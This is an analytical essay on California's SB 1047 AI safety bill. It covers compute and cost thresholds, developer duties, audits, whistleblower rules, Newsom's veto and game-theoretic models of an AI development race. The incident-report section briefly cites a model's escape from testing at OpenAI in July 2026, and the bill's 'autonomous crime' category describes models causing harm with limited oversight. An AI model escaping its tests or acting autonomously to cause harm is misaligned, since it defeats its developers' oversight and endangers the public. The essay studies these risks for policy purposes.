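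Adding a remedy also made the text less clear. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although it uses the word "prohibition". The policy analyst Dean Ball asked how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he also argued that enforcement would require a global body with dangerous amounts of power. The writer Scott Alexander answered that people can agree on a goal before they work out the details. Tegmark gave the example of child labor, which he said people were right to want banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

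Legislatures have to answer questions like Ball's. Nobody could have asked those questions about the CAIS sentence, because it proposes nothing to implement. CAIS gained the executives' signatures by making no proposal, but this left every decision about the law for later. Executives may accept some remedies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei and more than 1,200 other employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

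## What SB 1047 required for individual models

In writing SB 1047, legislators had to decide questions that the one-sentence statement had left open, starting with which AI systems a law on extreme risks should cover. Senator Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered fewer models than the first draft, which left it more open to the objection the governor based his veto on.

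### The test for a covered model

A new model counted as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million, not including salaries. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud rental prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips would use the same prices as one that rented them.

Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $278 million, so the definition would cover it. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount of computation, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At the same price, training such a model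 would cost about $14 million, and it would meet neither condition. The bill would therefore have applied to no model that existed while legislators were debating it.

Cheaper computing would have exempted some large models from the bill. If the rental price fell to $1 an hour, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would exceed the compute threshold but cost only about $83 million, so the bill would not cover it. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new oversight board. But only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

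The first draft, which went to the California Senate Judiciary Committee in February, had no cost condition and also covered smaller models with similar benchmark performance. The performance clause followed capability more closely, but developers would have had to predict a model's scores before training it. Removing the clause made the rule clearer for developers but excluded efficient models that performed just as well.

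The law blog Inside Global Tech traces some of SB 1047's concepts to the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. That order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. The order mainly required reporting, whereas the California bill added safety duties and penalties. Unlike SB 1047, the order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

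### Modified copies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on more data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties. At the example price of $2 an hour, that much fine-tuning would cost about $42 million. Below the threshold, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible for the modified copy, which the bill called a "covered model derivative".

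The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that an original developer could guarantee so much. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. The bill's threshold was nearly a third of the computing needed to make a covered model, so a developer would have had to anticipate a very wide range of changes by other people.

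The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. In the June version, every copy fine-tuned below the threshold counted as a derivative. Legislators later added the $10 million condition to both definitions, so under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This was a serious gap, because removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. A court might have closed it, since the bill called for a liberal reading in line with its purposes. Developers also still had to test for the risks of later modifications.

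### Duties before training

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-funded hackers, and put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for catastrophic risks and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a copy, though it could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public.

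This is less demanding than the affirmative safety case in CAIS's *Overview*, because a protocol mostly describes how the company will find out whether a model is safe. The February draft barred developers from starting to train a covered model while an unreasonable risk remained, but it let them escape many of the bill's duties by certifying in advance that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called a later version of this exemption a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The final bill had neither the exemption nor the bar on training.

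The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. Supporters of open-source AI had feared that the bill would require a kill switch in models that anyone could download. The June amendments excluded copies that the developer didn't control. This made the requirement feasible, but it also meant that the requirement provided no protection against a stolen model.

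SB 1047 also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. It would have fined these companies up to $50,000 for a first violation. The *Overview* had gone further, proposing to make cloud providers liable for the AI agents running on their machines.

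### Duties before use or release

After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it was meant to prevent. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

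The same restriction applied inside the company. A developer could train and evaluate a risky model but could not use it for other work, such as writing code for its successor. In 2024, few people outside the industry would have seen much difference between building a model and using it internally. The distinction matters more now that AI companies rely on agents for their own research, because a rule limited to public release would not cover that use.

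The bill's "reasonable care" standard was familiar because California law already makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill listed evidence for a court to consider, including how faithfully a developer had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was better or worse than those for comparably powerful models. Earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, which sounds closer to a guarantee.

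Developers would decide for themselves whether a model was safe to release, without needing an agency's approval, as the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* explains. This is much weaker than aircraft certification, which Hendrycks had recommended as an example in his selection paper. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, described the bill as codifying commitments that the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. Unlike a voluntary commitment, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic later abandoned, the bill's duty of care would have been legally binding.

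### Critical harm

The bill defined critical harm as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or materially enabled it:

- **Weapons:** somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- **Cyberattacks:** attacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model carries them out or gives precise instructions.
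- **Autonomous crime:** a model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.
- **Comparable harms:** other grave harms to public safety and security of similar severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be responsible for harm from a model repeating a public textbook. An earlier draft had a broader exclusion for harms that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee worried that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

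Weapons and cyberattacks belong mainly to the category that CAIS calls malicious use, and autonomous crime belongs to rogue AI. The bill did not list the AI race itself as a harm. Companies could compete by handing more and more decisions to machines until people could no longer take back control, without any particular model committing a crime or causing a measurable loss. A race could still lead to one of the listed disasters, for instance if a company skimped on security to keep up, so the bill addressed some of the possible results of a race.

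### Enforcement and penalties

The Attorney General could sue a developer for violating the bill. Except for whistleblower violations, which had a separate penalty, a developer faced civil penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. For the example model that cost $278 million, the caps would be about $28 million and $83 million.

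This formula matches the penalty poorly to the danger, because if two models caused the same disaster, the one that was cheaper to train would bring a smaller penalty. Even $83 million is small beside the $500 million of damage in the definition of critical harm. Damages were the more serious financial threat. The Attorney General could also seek these, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them.

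The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The final text did not require harm or an imminent threat for this, so a court could have acted before either arose. To find violations, the state could have used outside audits, incident reports and information from whistleblowers.

SB 1047 would have barred developers of covered models from using contracts to shift liability for violating the bill onto their customers. AI Now had wanted to stop developers of general-purpose AI from shifting liability this way, and CAIS had endorsed the idea in 2023. Because the bill's ban was limited to covered models and violations of the bill, it would have done little about the present harms that most concerned AI Now.

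### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house, which in the 80-member Assembly meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received there.

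In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. That day he also announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, still called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

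Newsom's main objection was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed "the most basic functions", regardless of whether they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

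### Size and cost as measures of danger

The complaint about basic functions is the weaker of the two. The bill placed duties on the developer of a model and did not require a separate safety protocol for each product that used it. A general-purpose model that summarizes emails for one customer might help another plan an attack, and someone who steals the model can use it for anything. Rules based on use work better for problems such as discrimination in hiring, where the employer's use of the system causes the harm. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi described the choice as between requiring developers to build the most capable systems safely and letting them build unsafe ones first.

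The complaint about smaller models is more serious. The campaign page's defense of the bill was that the extreme abilities the bill addressed did not exist yet, but models trained in the next couple of years might have them, so the developers of the most advanced models should take precautions first. On this view, size only has to identify the models likely to acquire a new dangerous ability first, even if it doesn't measure danger exactly. Newsom's argument is also an odd reason to veto the whole bill, because a law that misses some dangerous models can be extended to cover them.

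But cheap models caught up quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The number of operations in a training run is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters in use (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the bill's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier.

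DeepSeek spent more than $5.6 million to develop the model, because that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. But the bill's $100 million cost condition counted only the computing used in training, and V3 would have fallen far below it. The state agency couldn't have brought V3 under the bill by updating the compute threshold, because the model still wouldn't have met the cost condition. The February draft's clause on similar performance might have covered V3. Newsom's objection is therefore much stronger against the final bill than against the first draft.

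Biology provides some evidence for his worry about specialized models. The Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, trained the largest version of Evo 2, a model of DNA, with about 2 × 10^24 operations. In 2025 scientists at the institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. These viruses don't infect people, and the developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data. Still, a model well below SB 1047's threshold could help design a working virus. The lower biological threshold in Biden's executive order would have covered Evo 2's largest version, so California could have addressed this weakness and still used a threshold based on computing.

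## Parts of SB 1047 aimed at organizations, competition and public capacity

SB 1047 required developers to test and safeguard large models. It also had clauses on how developers were run, how companies sold computing power and access to models, and what the state could do. People argued about these clauses less than about the compute threshold, although the clauses were closer to the causes of risk that CAIS's papers describe. Between February and August 2024, legislators kept most of the clauses on companies' internal organization and strengthened some of them, but they cut back or removed those on markets and public capacity.

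### Protection for whistleblowers

Under the February draft, developers could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about violations of the bill's safety duties, or retaliate against those who did. Employees often know about a danger long before an outside tester could find it. But California's Labor Code already protected people who reported violations of the law, and the draft did little more than extend that protection to the new duties.

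The clause was stronger in the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which required developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The developer had to tell the employee every month what it was doing about the report, and to share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest. The definition of "employee" now included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing dangerous capabilities.

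In early June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that special corporate governance arrangements wouldn't change this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis of the bill with this letter and reported that Senator Wiener had agreed to work on broader protections.

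The final text let employees report to the state's Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General, and barred developers from using employment contracts to stop them from doing so. It also protected warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. These protections applied only to companies with at least one covered model, but extended to every model those companies built. They were therefore partly a rule on the company, and they partly addressed Newsom's objection about smaller models.

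The fictional chief risk officer in the *Overview*, who resigned under an agreement not to criticize the company, could have used this clause to warn the Attorney General, because it counted corporate officers as employees. The Attorney General could then have published the complaint. But the clause did not protect anyone who went to a journalist, so the public would have heard about the danger only if an official decided to tell them.

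### Senior staff and signatures

The bill required developers to make named senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed the safety and security protocol. The reasoning, familiar from other industries, is that when a safety rule is everyone's job, people may neglect it without anyone having to answer for it.

The February version of the bill also required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify the company's compliance every year. By April the executive had to sign under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie could be a crime. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the amendments that Wiener announced on August 15 removed the perjury penalty. The newspaper reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

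The final text called the document a "statement of compliance" but kept a useful requirement from June. The executive had to describe how they had checked the company's compliance, including the materials they had read and the tests they had relied on. They also had to assess the risk that the company could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm. An honest assessment of that risk would have been valuable, but awkward for the company if a disaster followed.

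These duties do less to reduce organizational risk than they appear to. The senior staff responsible for compliance with the protocol had no special power to challenge a decision to build or release a model. The chief technology officer, who could sign the yearly statement, may well be the person most eager to release the model.

### Audits

The February draft required developers to audit their own compliance, "including through third parties as appropriate", and directed a new state office to accredit outside firms. The April text made the accreditation scheme optional. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but complained to the California Senate Judiciary Committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It recommended giving the state office the power to audit, or requiring audits by firms the office had certified.

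The Assembly committee took up the second idea in June. From January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. The bill still did not require a government license, but a private auditor could have held up a release by refusing to issue the certificate.

The final text brought audits forward by two years and dropped the certificate. From January 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and assessed the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

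The final bill moved audits earlier but gave auditors less power. A company that released a new model every three months could have released four between audits. Developers would have chosen their own auditors, and the state would no longer have accredited the firms. The state would have written binding rules for audits and could have fined auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke them, but those rules weren't due until January 2027. For the first year, auditors would have had only their profession's general best practices to follow, in a field with very little experience to draw on.

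### Incident reports

Every version of the bill from February to August gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model, a serious failure of the controls on it, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. By June the definition covered only incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. An escape from testing like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 would probably have qualified if the model was large enough, but a developer could have argued that a smaller failure did not.

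The more important change was that the final text sent the reports to the Attorney General and did not require anyone to publish them. The February version sent them to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would have published them without naming the company. Other developers could then have learned from near-misses elsewhere, a habit researchers found in high-reliability organizations.

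Having companies report to an official who could sue them may have suited enforcement, but it's a poor way to learn from accidents. A company in that position has a reason to say as little as possible, and other companies would not have seen its report.

### Prices for computing and models

The bill required companies that operated large computing clusters and developers that sold access to a covered model to charge uniform, published prices. It also barred them from discriminating unlawfully or behaving anticompetitively when deciding who got access. By the Senate hearing in April, legislators had added an exception that let cluster operators give discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

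Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained the reason in a letter that the Senate committee quoted. The group wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and also owned businesses that supplied or used them. The companies could therefore offer better terms to some competitors than to others, which put independent startups at a disadvantage.

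It's unclear how much the rule would have changed. It required uniform prices "at a given level of quality and quantity", so a cloud company could apparently still have charged less per chip to customers who bought more, and the leading AI developers buy the most.

The Assembly committee's June analysis still included the price rule, but the final text did not. Its numbering skips section 22605, where the rule used to be. None of the opponents quoted in the two committees' analyses singled out the rule for criticism, so it is hard to tell whether legislators dropped it because of industry pressure or to simplify the bill.

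It is also unclear whether losing the price rule made anyone less safe. The rule was meant to help smaller companies compete, but CAIS's papers attribute much of the danger to competition, and cheaper computing for startups could have added more competitors. But the *Overview* also warns about a few companies controlling the most powerful AI, and a fairer market for computing might have made that less likely. Which effect matters more depends on whether the startups would have built their own frontier models or mostly used other companies' models.

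### Customer checks

Under the bill, operators of computing clusters had to check their biggest customers, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules, which make it harder to launder money. They had to record each such customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. They had to keep these records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request.

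The final text kept this clause with small changes. The February draft required operators to check the information once a year. The final text required a new check each time a customer came back to use that much computing, and it let a corporate customer give the company's contact details instead of an individual's.

Wiener told the Senate committee that the checks would help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries", one of the few mentions of rivalry between states in the case for the bill. The clause required operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines, but it did not require them to turn away suspicious customers or alert anyone. If a company working for a foreign army had rented a cluster in California under its real name, the operator could have recorded the details and kept serving it, and the records would have been most useful to investigators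 afterwards.

### CalCompute

The bill would also have created a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate committee's analysis cites figures from *The Washington Post* to explain the need for one. Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three. Academic researchers often depended on companies for computing power, and some said this pushed them toward commercially useful work.

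The public computing cluster matters for safety because independent researchers can't easily study large models without large computers. As proposed in February, it would focus mainly on research into the "safe and secure deployment" of large AI models, along with wider access to innovation. CAIS already did something similar on a small scale with the computing cluster it lends to outside labs.

The idea was popular. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, praised it. The Future of Life Institute liked it but worried about a provision that let the state accept private donations for the cluster. Much of that money would probably come from the large companies the bill was supposed to regulate, which could then gain influence over the project and later rules.

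The February draft required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants and create the CalCompute cluster. The final text, from August, instead set up a consortium of 14 people, including academics, labor representatives and ethicists, to design a framework for the cluster and report to the legislature by January 2026. The cluster would preferably be located within the University of California, which could take private donations for it. Safety research was no longer the stated main focus, though the cluster was still supposed to promote AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Under both versions, work would begin only after the legislature provided the money.

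### The Frontier Model Division and the Board

The Frontier Model Division was the most ambitious of the bill's public-capacity provisions. The February draft would have created it as a new office in the Department of Technology, funded by fees on developers. It would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, published summaries of them, written safety standards, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and helped the governor decide when an AI incident was a state of emergency. The *Overview* had called for regulators with their own expert staff, and the division was the closest the bill came to creating such a regulator.

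Two of the Division's smaller tasks had more to do with competition. It was to monitor how the markets for AI models were working, and to run confidential forums where developers could share their best methods of managing risk without breaking antitrust law. A company that has found a good safeguard may want to keep it secret for commercial advantage, or may worry that discussing it with rivals will look like collusion. The forums could have reduced both problems a little. Neither task was in the text that the Assembly committee considered in June.

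That committee made the Division more powerful in other ways, giving it the job of accrediting auditors and the authority to change the compute thresholds from 2027. Because these powers would determine which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied, the committee put a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of the Division.

In August legislators dropped the Division from the bill and kept the Board, which would have had nine seats. Five were for people from the open-source community and the AI industry and experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two of the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, so the industry's representative would have had to come from a company the bill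 did not cover.

The Board would have had much less to do than the Division. The Government Operations Agency, which already existed, would have written the rules on thresholds and audits and the guidance on preventing harm, and the Board would have approved them. Developers would have sent their statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, whose office would have needed to find the technical expertise to understand them. The bill also no longer included the fees.

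### The clauses and CAIS's four categories

The table sets these clauses beside the four categories of risk in the *Overview*.

| Clause | Cause of risk it addressed | Closest CAIS category | February to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Companies that hide dangers | Organizational risks | Strengthened |
| Senior staff and signed statements | Nobody answers for safety | Organizational risks | Kept, without the perjury penalty |
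| Third-party audits | Companies that judge their own compliance | Organizational risks | Made mandatory |
| Incident reports | Failures that outsiders never hear about | Organizational risks and rogue AIs | Kept, without publication |
| Price rule | Large companies that favor their partners | None directly | Removed |
| Customer checks | Dangerous customers who rent computing | Malicious use | Kept |
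| CalCompute | Researchers who lack computing power | None directly | Reduced to a plan |
| Forums for developers | Companies that don't share safety methods | Organizational risks and the AI race | Removed |
| Frontier Model Division | A state without enough expertise | All four, indirectly | Replaced by a Board with a smaller role |

The AI race appears by name only in connection with the forums, and the link is modest, because sharing safety methods makes caution easier but doesn't give anyone a reason to slow down.

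### What the bill left out of the race analysis

The bill did not address much of what CAIS's papers say about races. It did not limit how quickly a developer could follow one model with a more powerful one. Testing would have taken some time, and the auditor's certificate in the June version might have delayed releases, but the final bill dropped it.

No clause in SB 1047 helped companies agree to slow down. The forums covered methods of managing risk, so a developer that wanted to propose a joint pause would have had to rely on a different law.

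Military use was largely outside the bill. Its definition of "person" excluded governments, so its duties didn't apply to a government that trained its own model. The final text also excused developers from the safety duties wherever these would strictly conflict with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract had ruled out a safeguard, the developer could have left it out, but the duties would still have applied when it sold the same model to anyone else. California couldn't have done much about the armed forces in any case, but the *Overview* treats the military race as one of the two main forms of the AI race.

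The bill also did not address automation, so a company could have replaced its entire workforce with a covered model without violating it. The final text mentioned workers only in connection with CalCompute, whose planners had to recommend ways to strengthen the state's technology workforce and use current public employees.

SB 1047 did not require data documentation, which the *Overview* lists among its remedies for the race. This omission is less significant than it looks because a separate California bill in the same session, AB 2013, would make developers publish documentation about their training data. SB 1047 was one of dozens of AI bills before the legislature that year, so it could reasonably leave some subjects to the others.

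### Structural clauses or aids to enforcement

The clauses on audits, senior staff, signed statements and the Board mainly helped the state enforce its rules on models, even though they did so through requirements on the company. The audits checked compliance with the duties to test and safeguard covered models, so without those duties auditors would have had nothing to check. The roles of the senior staff and the signed statements also depended on those duties, and the Board would have had little left to approve without them.

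The price rule, the forums, CalCompute and most of the incident reporting would have worked without any duties tied to individual models. The final whistleblower clause would have too, because it protected warnings about danger even when the company had broken no law. That clause is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wide sense, though not in CAIS's narrower one.

Except for whistleblower protection, the clauses that could work without the model rules tended to be weakened or removed during the year. The audit requirements were strengthened, partly because the model rules depended on them. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute all returned in SB 53 the following year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

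The bill's clauses do not all necessarily express CAIS's views, since its three co-sponsors had different interests. Encode Justice's letter to the Senate committee concentrated on testing, cybersecurity and monitoring of large models. Economic Security California Action defended the price rule and complained that the AI market had too little competition. This complaint is in tension with papers that attribute much of the danger to competition. The two views are compatible if the aim is to let many companies use AI on fair terms while reducing the pressure to hurry on the few that build frontier models, but the bill did not separate these two aims.

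In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted in June, the CAIS Action Fund supported the market clauses in general terms, praising the bill for "leveling the playing field for academics and startups", but its main argument was about "serious risks that the most powerful systems might pose". The passage that the Senate committee quoted from the Center in April was about the extinction statement and signs that the next generation of models might have dangerous new abilities. Neither passage mentions a race between developers. Of the sponsors whose letters the two committees quoted, only Economic Security California Action argued from the structure of the industry.

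## Whether rules on models can weaken a race

The sponsors of SB 1047 mostly didn't present it as a way to slow a race, but it might have weakened one anyway. If every large developer has to test its models properly, none of them falls behind the others by testing. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument for a common standard in the *Overview*, and if it's right, the bill may fully fit CAIS's diagnosis.

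### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to build a large model. Each can be careful, which takes time, or fast, which means skipping some safety work. The numbers in the table are invented and stand for profit.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A is fast** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

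A earns 4 more by being fast than by being careful if B is careful, and 3 more if B is fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up fast and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The race is a bad result for the companies even without counting the danger to the public, which these numbers leave out.

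Suppose a law punishes companies that skip the safety work. If the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is above 4, each company does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Both then earn 10, and neither pays a penalty. Both companies are richer because the law restricts them, which explains why a company might ask for such a law.

A slightly smaller penalty of 3.5 would stop only one of the two companies from racing. A company with a careful rival still does better by being fast (10.5 against 10), while a company with a fast rival does better by being careful (4 against 3.5). If enforcement is weak and only one violation in ten leads to punishment, the penalty has to exceed 40, nearly three times what a lone fast company earns.

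This is a good argument for rules on models. It doesn't require anyone to be unselfish, and the law doesn't have to mention competition.

But the game also predicts that both companies would welcome the law, and in 2024 many real companies didn't. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported opposition from much of Big Tech, and in June 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the regulation was too early. A company that expects to win the race may prefer a chance at a payoff of 14 to a certain 10, and a company that doubts the danger will see safety tests mainly as a burden.

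Industry opinion has since moved closer to the game-theoretic account of the race. AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026 acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an essay that Lawfare discussed, Amodei called for a mix of voluntary measures and government action that would "bind everyone".

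### A company outside the jurisdiction

A third company, C, could be abroad, where the law doesn't apply. Suppose C is fast and takes 3 units of profit from each careful company at home but only 1 from each fast one. A and B then earn 7 each if both are careful and 6 each if both are fast. If only one is fast, it earns 13 and the other earns 1. Being fast now gains a company 6 if its rival is careful and 5 if its rival is fast, so an expected penalty of 5 is no longer enough to keep both careful.

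The legislature could make A and B careful again by raising the penalty above 6, but C would still be fast. The law would control competition between A and B, but not how quickly the fastest company moved or how much safety work the least careful one skipped.

A similar argument applies to countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, after multiplying the rival's by a number for the strength of the rivalry. The paper concludes that a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. That follows almost directly from the definition, which doesn't include safety. A government that counted an accident with its own AI as a security risk might decide differently.

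Axios reported that American labs and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that a regulatory agency for AI would handicap the United States because China wouldn't adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Those rules are weak evidence that China would adopt the same constraints, though, because labeling content burdens a developer much less than delaying a model.

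### Racing to the Precipice

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed models of the race. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

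Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/n in added risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

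s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same settings, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams with half as much enmity, both choose complete safety. If two teams at full enmity know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to two-thirds.

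Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a regulator, but one can easily be added. Suppose a law requires both teams to keep their safety level at 0.9 or above, again with no information about capabilities. Each would like to go lower, so both choose exactly 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 10 percent. Each team still wins half the time, so neither loses anything in the race.

If the law binds only one of the two teams, the unregulated team does best with a safety level of about 0.75. It then wins about 64 percent of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is about 20 percent. Regulating one team thus achieves about three-quarters of what regulating both would. The unregulated team is also more careful than it was without the law, because a disaster would waste its new advantage.

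### Later models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less optimistic about partial rules. In the paper's model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds, so to accept another month's delay, a racing lab needs a reduction in risk 33 times as large as the labs would need if they decided together.

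Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Racing labs take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximize the labs' joint payoff, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If only one lab obeyed the limit, the other two would reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as under the common limit.

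These numbers come from a scenario and aren't forecasts. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe from racing, the 33 falls to about 7. The common limit is also far stricter than anything in SB 1047. It would let labs use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, which would nearly halt that research.

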